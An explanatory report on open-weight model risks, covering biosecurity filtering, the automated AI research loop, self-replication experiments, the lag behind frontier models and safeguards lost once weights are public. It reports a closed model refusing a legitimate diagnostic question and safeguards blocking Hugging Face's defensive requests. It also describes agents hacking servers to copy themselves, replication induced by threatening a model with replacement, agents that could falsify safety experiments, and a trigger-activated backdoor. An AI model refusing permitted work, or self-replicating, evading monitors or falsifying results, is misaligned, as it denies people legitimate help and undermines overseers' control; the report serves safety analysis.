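Guerra's team at RAND found that several open-weight models were quite comparable to frontier models in biology, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and "pretty trivial". A company may respond to a high rating by protecting a closed model with filters and monitoring, but an open model of equal ability raises the same concern and lacks those protections.

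The protections also get in the way of ordinary research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking six models the same legitimate question about a technique used in medical diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other five answered, and a molecular biologist scored the two best reports, both from open-weight models, at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. One question isn't enough to rank the models, but the result shows why some biologists value open ones.

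### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer who wants to publish weights needs a safeguard that stays in the model. Trained refusals leave the underlying knowledge in place, and earlier methods of suppressing it typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried instead to prevent the model from learning that knowledge.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they filtered the training data with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter, which used only the list, removed 8 to 9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats.

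The gap largely remained throughout 10,000 steps of further training, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards.

10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms. Each run took 17 hours on two chips, or around $100 of rented computing, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that continuing would cost little more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good data. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, although it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. But they don't know how much data an attacker would need.

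A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with such a search tool could read the documents without a model. The design problem in Zhang and colleagues' study fits this view, since AI gave no advantage to novices who already had the key paper. But one flawed comparison can't settle the question, and models are good at explaining difficult papers.

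It is also unclear whether filtering would work on a frontier model. The test models were small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect measure. On the original version of the main test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues used versions with answers that were harder to guess.

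Filtering still looks like the most promising safeguard for open weights, because it takes few resources and doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. But it also makes the model less useful to people who need the missing knowledge for vaccines or diagnosis. A company with a closed model could supply that knowledge separately to users it trusts, but a developer who publishes weights can't choose who gets it.

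### Specialised biological models

Biological design tools matter here as well as chatbots. They learn from biological data such as DNA sequences and can generate new sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model with the right data can be powerful.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the institute's Evo 1 and Evo 2 models to design complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. This goes beyond a test score because the researchers made and tested the viruses. But they were specialists with a laboratory, so the result is evidence about what AI adds to expertise, not about whether AI can replace it.

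Evo 2's developers published its weights but left some viral data out of the training set. A genome model can't refuse a request as a chatbot can, so the choice of training data matters even more. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have studied how well such exclusions hold up when someone deliberately trains an open genome model further.

Defenders use the same models. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2 to look for worrying features in genetic samples. The team could do this because Evo 2's weights were open, but they kept their own code private for biosecurity reasons and share it only after reviewing each request.

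### Barriers outside the model

An attacker needs much more than information, so governments can also intervene at later stages. RAND proposes four layers of defence: limiting access to dangerous information, stopping attackers from getting materials, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly enough to trace an attack and deter others. Only the first depends mainly on how developers release their models.

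Some of this work has begun. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise", according to a news digest from Homeland Security Newswire. Such rules apply whichever model a customer has used, including an openly released one that can't be withdrawn.

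## The extrapolations to automated AI research and self-replication

AI systems that do AI research could speed up all the other trends, and systems that copy themselves from computer to computer could be hard to shut down. Tests have found parts of both abilities, but each becomes self-sustaining only above a certain threshold. AI has to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it, and each copy of a model has to make more than one further copy before someone shuts it down.

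### A simple model of the research loop

One way to measure progress is by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the inverse of that amount algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, half the compute is enough. A simple version of their model is

dA/dt = k × A^φ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency improves. The constant k stands for inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers and chips, which the model holds fixed. Past progress uses up the easy ideas, which slows research, but it also produces better AI, which can help with the research. The exponent φ combines these two effects.

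The percentage growth rate is k × A^(φ−1), so it rises over time only if φ is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

| φ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 48 months | 11 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.8 years |

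With φ at 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind. Efficiency can't actually become infinite, so φ would have to fall at some point, but efficiency could grow a lot before then.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the exponent has been well below 1, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up steady growth. AI is different because the product can do some of the research. But in this model, even if AI did all of the research, progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. This contrasts with the mathematician I. J. Good's claim in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

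Faster progress doesn't prove that the loop is strong, either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, for example because more contributors work in parallel. AI companies have been growing their staff and chips two- to threefold a year. So even if capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, as METR estimated, the loop could still be weak.

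### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help for the loop to sustain itself. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, meaning staff and computing for research, have both tripled each year, so tripling efficiency takes three times the effort. In a self-sustaining loop, AI would have to supply that extra effort. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points, so a seven-point gain would have to triple research effort, or increase it by around 15% for each point.

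Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point a model gains in capability score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is 9% a point, compounded. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, the gain over those 16 points would have to be roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still too weak for this, although it seems to be strengthening.

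The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would amount to only about 4% per point.

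The threshold is just as uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below their estimate of what AI already contributes. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

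### What the developers report

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). "Leads" refers to level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating.

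The rise from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change. If much of the work was already close to level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of it to level 4. The index also measures how much supervision the work needs, not how much faster it gets done. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a test that comes closer to measuring productivity, under which AI has automated most of a company's research once doing without it would harm the company more than laying off half of the software engineers and researchers.

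OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet the company's October success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was only 35%. Both claims can be true because the intern works under human direction, while the success rate includes only tasks that agents finished without help.

Models have improved quickly on benchmarks of well-defined research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. Original research is harder for them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from unpublished conference papers to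 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, though they fit METR's November finding that models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

### What could hold the loop back

The slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI made 80% of a project ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would go only 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would go only five times faster.

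Compute for experiments could be a tighter limit. OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work besides the final training of its models. An agent that proposes ten times as many ideas still has to wait for chips to test them on. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so developers would need more training compute to benefit from them.

AI may also be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same. If AI makes the first stage free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which AI research speeds up and then slows down. They think rapid gains are more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in work that requires broader judgement.

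Automated research can cause problems even if it doesn't speed up progress, because people may lose track of what the agents are doing. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents could falsify safety experiments or use a company's computers for unapproved research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them. The company depends heavily on these automatic checks, though they may be good.

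The important question for open release is whether someone with a downloaded model could run the research loop on their own. Clymer and colleagues are most worried about agents that could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. They call the routes to such rapid improvement speculative. That compute limit is also high, since hardly anyone outside the largest companies and governments could afford even one frontier training run. As long as experiments need that much compute, publishing weights gives outsiders a better research assistant, but not the means to overtake the frontier. Cheap improvements to existing models, like the ones that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, are a more realistic concern.

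### Tests of self-replication

A model replicates itself when it gets a copy of its weights and scaffold running on another computer. To do this on the open internet, it would have to obtain computing power and its own weights, set up the copy and keep it running. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AISI, tests simplified versions of these skills separately.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence and undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of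 four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Other researchers have induced attempts, for example by telling a model that its developer will replace it.

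Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded this ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those requirements in 2026. OpenAI also moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

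### Open models that copied themselves

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the first full test of self-replication with open-weight models. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and start a working copy of a model there. Earlier studies had either given the agent access to the second machine or tested hacking and copying separately.

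| Model | Access | Runs that produced a working copy, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open weights | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open weights | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
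| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 |

The closed models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. They also used a different scaffold, and these two differences make the table only a rough comparison of open and closed models. Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, since someone who holds the weights can train refusals away. Excluding them makes a large difference for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused in 62% of its runs.

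In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and each new copy carried out the next attack. But Air and colleagues had prepared the machines. Each one had suitable chips, a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents also received their target's address. The demonstration shows that the steps can work together, which RepliBench couldn't show, but not how often they would work against real servers.

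*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested a different skill, asking models to write a "genome", a set of instructions for replication. A genome succeeded if its copy could produce another viable copy. Five frontier models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters succeeded. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers did. Writing such instructions is much easier than taking over a defended computer.

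### Why open weights are a special case

To escape, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer. An open model can skip this step because its weights are already public. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without being told to, instead of copying them from the first machine.

The developer of an open model also couldn't deactivate it the way OpenAI deactivated its research model after the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if investigators found and shut down every running copy, anyone with the file could start another.

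Someone might also free a model on purpose, to make money, to cause damage or just to see what happens. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a LessWrong post that criticises *AI 2027* and similar scenarios for leaving out open models, predicts that more people will deliberately give up control of their agents. The lack of spontaneous attempts is therefore less reassuring for open models than for closed ones, because an open model doesn't need any inclination to replicate if its operator tells it to.

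Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that such models would matter little. In that scenario, AI research accelerates so much that a model a year behind the frontier is hopelessly outclassed, and governments could use far stronger systems to find and stop anyone misusing it. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident of this. The post's author objected that if a rogue model is terrifying in 2028, an equally capable open model should still be alarming in 2029.

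Their disagreement depends largely on the research loop. If the loop becomes self-sustaining, the leading closed models could become far more capable than open ones and give defenders a large advantage, but those closed models would then be the greater danger. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop is still too weak, defenders can't count on that advantage, and a freed open model would face defences not much more capable than itself.

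### Hardware, costs and detection

Copies of a model spread like an infection. Suppose each copy finds n suitable computers before someone shuts it down, and copies itself to each with probability p. It makes n × p further copies on average, and the population can keep growing only if that number is above 1. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, each copy would need to find just over three suitable computers. At 6%, the rate for some runs in which each copy had to launch the next attack, it would need about 17. If each copy made only 0.8 further copies on average, an outbreak that began with one copy would end after an average of about five in total.

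The experiments give some evidence about p on easy targets but none about n. A suitable computer needs powerful graphics chips, enough storage, an internet connection and a flaw the model can exploit. Few servers on the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding the ones a model can also break into is probably the main obstacle.

An agent that rents computers doesn't need to break into them, but someone has to pay. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. A human operator could easily afford a few copies. An agent with no human backer would have to earn the money, and honest work might not pay enough, because customers could run the same model themselves at the same cost. Fraud or theft could pay better, but would also draw attention from banks and police.

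Detection is harder to judge. Air and colleagues point out that a model can copy itself in 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes 10 days to notice an intrusion. But the 10-day figure covers all kinds of intrusion, including small programs that are easy to hide. The larger Qwen model takes up 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive chips, and their owner would probably notice that they were busy. Large downloads and heavily used chips are normal in a data centre that runs AI, though, so a copy there might go unnoticed for longer.

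These obstacles matter less to a criminal who wants a few hundred agents for a month than they would to a model running indefinitely without human help. Criminals already run networks of hijacked computers, and an AI agent could help such a network adapt to each new target. They can install copies of an open model themselves, so self-replication would mainly save them work and make the network harder to dismantle.

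The hardware barrier also depends on the model. GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than the small Qwen models, but its uncompressed weights fill about 19 chips. At $1 to $2 per chip-hour, one copy would cost around $14,000 to $27,000 a month. So for now, the open models that could spread most easily are among the less capable ones. That could change quickly, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 13% of its runs, while its predecessor, a model of the same size on the same hardware, never produced a working copy.

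## How quickly open models catch up, and what is lost once weights are public

The best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test and how the lag is measured. That gives governments and companies some time to prepare for a new dangerous ability, but it doesn't stop the ability from spreading. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer use most of the safeguards it could have used otherwise.

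### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Better chips are one reason. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in chips used for machine learning has doubled about every two years. Chips that can work with less precise numbers have added as much as another factor of ten.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute, usually matter more. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to match a leading image classifier from 2012. A later analysis found that the compute needed for image classification halved every nine months. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2024 and 2026 estimates of even faster gains.

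| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Image classifiers, up to 2022 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2024 study | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 1 year |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different tasks and periods. Improvements also tend to arrive as separate inventions, so including one more good year can change an estimate a lot.

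Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. If each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing and better methods cut the computing needed to a third, the cost of training an equally good model falls 4.5-fold a year, to about $110 million after one year and $5.5 million after three. If methods cut the computing needed to a tenth each year instead, the cost falls to about $2.2 million after two years. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. As a rough check, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

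Developers can save even more through distillation, in which they collect a stronger model's answers to many questions and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model benefits from trial and error that another company has already paid for, as s1 did when it learned to reason from 1,000 examples.

The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many people believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, which several leading Chinese companies deny. In 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak results in building exploits support the accusation. Distillation could explain those results, because a model learns little from another model's refusals, but Moonshot may instead have trained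 Kimi K3 less on hacking.

### More developers catch up while the leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. Leading developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they can stay ahead while others reach their earlier level.

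If the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls 4.5-fold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach that level about 18 months after the leader. One with a thousandth of the budget would need about four and a half years. This assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of new methods at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The last assumption no longer holds once weights are published, because someone with no training budget gets the capability on the day of release.

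Open-weight developers have caught up faster than the budget calculation suggests. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, 148 points on its Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. Even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, they would cut it only about threefold in that time. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and each score has a margin of several points. Still, ordinary progress in methods probably can't explain the whole difference. Distillation, heavier post-training or tuning to the benchmarks could explain some of it.

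The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. Once an agent can break into most poorly defended small companies, a better agent is not much more useful to a criminal who attacks only such companies.

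Dangerous abilities may not always appear first in the models trained with the most compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model to reach an open model's score and counting the time between them. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and counts to the day the weights became public. Tests of the lag in hacking come from CAISI, from the UK institute AISI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from the safety group Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder covers in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers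 find*. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking alone.

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | General | 3 months on average (7 points) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average (8 points) |
| Raschka, major releases since 2024 | General | About 2 to 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
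| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month average looks slightly low. The best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so a gap of eight points is nearly seven months of progress. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. But each score is uncertain by several points, which can easily shift the estimated lag by a couple of months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure from Mozilla similar to Epoch's.

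The lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, but 93 days behind by 3 December, because a month had passed without a better open model. A lag measured on release day therefore understates the usual gap. Mantell and Stewart's figure for GLM-5.3 counts back from late October. If the lag is counted from the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights, the same scores put it at about four to six months.

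None of these figures clearly shows whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Raschka's results show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind in December 2026. Companies may also have had better private models for months before releasing them, in which case all these figures understate the lag.

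### AISI's comparison of open and closed hackers

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, chosen from its full set of 96 to allow comparison with older models. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

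GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", the simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its average was similar to Claude Opus 4.5's, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released.

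The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. AISI compared each open model with the closed model it had matched on the short tasks. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | One run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network | Average cost of a short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
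| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns that it can't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

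In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

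Kimi K3's weights came out within four months of the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the attack. The lag was short when measured by the date of a first success, but clearly longer when measured by reliability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the same pattern on another set of long attacks. Every model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed that summer, but the best closed models remained much better at keeping a long operation going.

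### What a steady lag means for a danger threshold

If the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months and open models follow L months behind, an open model has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago:

h_open = h_frontier × 2^(−L/d)

If open models lag the frontier by four months and the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, open models have half the frontier's horizon. Lyptus Research estimates both the lag and the doubling time at 5.7 months, which gives the same ratio. When the best closed models could complete three-hour hacking tasks with 50% success, open models would have managed tasks of about an hour and a half at the same success rate.

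AISI found that the lag has narrowed, but by this formula open models are no closer to the frontier in the length of task they can complete, because the frontier is moving faster. In late 2025, AISI thought the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months, so a lag of 6 to 10 months put open models at 42 to 59% of the frontier's horizon. With the later doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months puts them at 36 to 55%.

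A danger threshold, however, stays where it is. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, and the frontier is now at 10 hours with a four-month lag and doubling time:

| Months from now | Frontier | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 4 | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 | 80 hours | 40 hours |

The open model crosses the threshold in month 12, four months after the frontier does. By then the best closed model is twice as capable as the open one, but the open one is still dangerous. A nine-month lag would delay the open model's crossing only to month 17.

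Tom's Hardware suggests that open models' lag could grow to nine months. The US has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. It would disappear if a leading company released its best model openly, and it would keep growing if open-weight developers stopped publishing. Developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

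Users can also make up for part of the lag by using more tokens on each task. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it had 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. This increase exceeds the twofold difference between open and closed models, and open models' tokens are often much cheaper. But open models may not gain as much from extra tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the same allowance as its rivals on AISI's simulated network and still did badly.

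### What defenders can do with the time

A few more months before open models catch up can help a lot if a defender is nearly fast enough. If a company needs nine months to fix its main weaknesses, a four-month lag leaves it exposed for five months, while a seven-month lag leaves it exposed for only two.

Developers of closed models can use the time before open models catch up to give software maintainers early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Pilz and colleagues also want them to tell governments what dangerous abilities they have found, so that officials can prepare. For biology, preparing could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA before open models have the same abilities. The leading companies could also run many copies of their better models to detect attacks.

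This works only where defence can keep up. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. In software, the slow part is often getting a fix to users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used patches that hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each.

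A closed model's head start is of little use to defenders who can't use the model for security work. According to @IT, when Hugging Face came under attack, it first tried closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used one of Z.ai's open GLM models instead.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A developer that publishes weights gives up control of every copy.

| Safeguard | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
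|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can check every request | Only companies that host the model can do this, and only for their own customers |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off a user | The user can change host or run a private copy |
| Updates | A fix reaches everyone at once | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
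| Trained refusals | Users can try to get around them but can't edit the model | They remain in the file until someone trains them away |
| Data filtering | The model lacks the missing knowledge | The gap remains until someone fills it through training or supplies the information |

Hosting companies preserve some of the first two safeguards, since many people use open models through an online service. A licence can give the developer some influence over those companies. TechInformed reports that Moonshot requires some businesses that offer Kimi K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement, but this requirement doesn't apply to internal use.

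Trained refusals are weak even before anyone removes them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but none of the exploit-building tasks. The model also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on misuse because it tested the model without altering the weights.

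Data filtering lasts longer, at least for the biology that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It's less clear how a developer could filter out hacking skills without making a model worse at programming, since the two require much of the same knowledge.

Publication also makes it harder for honest users to know what they are running. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a guide by Microsoft and Nvidia that advises companies to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file matches the original. Researchers have used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the altered model revealed passwords when its input contained a particular trigger. Checking a signature would detect a change to the file, but would not show whether the original was safe.

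The permanence has advantages too. AISI notes that users of an open model can keep their data private and needn't worry that its developer will change or retire it. Researchers can study the weights directly, and some of AISI's own safety work depends on this. These benefits all depend on people having their own copies of the model, so a developer can't offer them and still be able to recall it.

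### What it takes to run the largest open models

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

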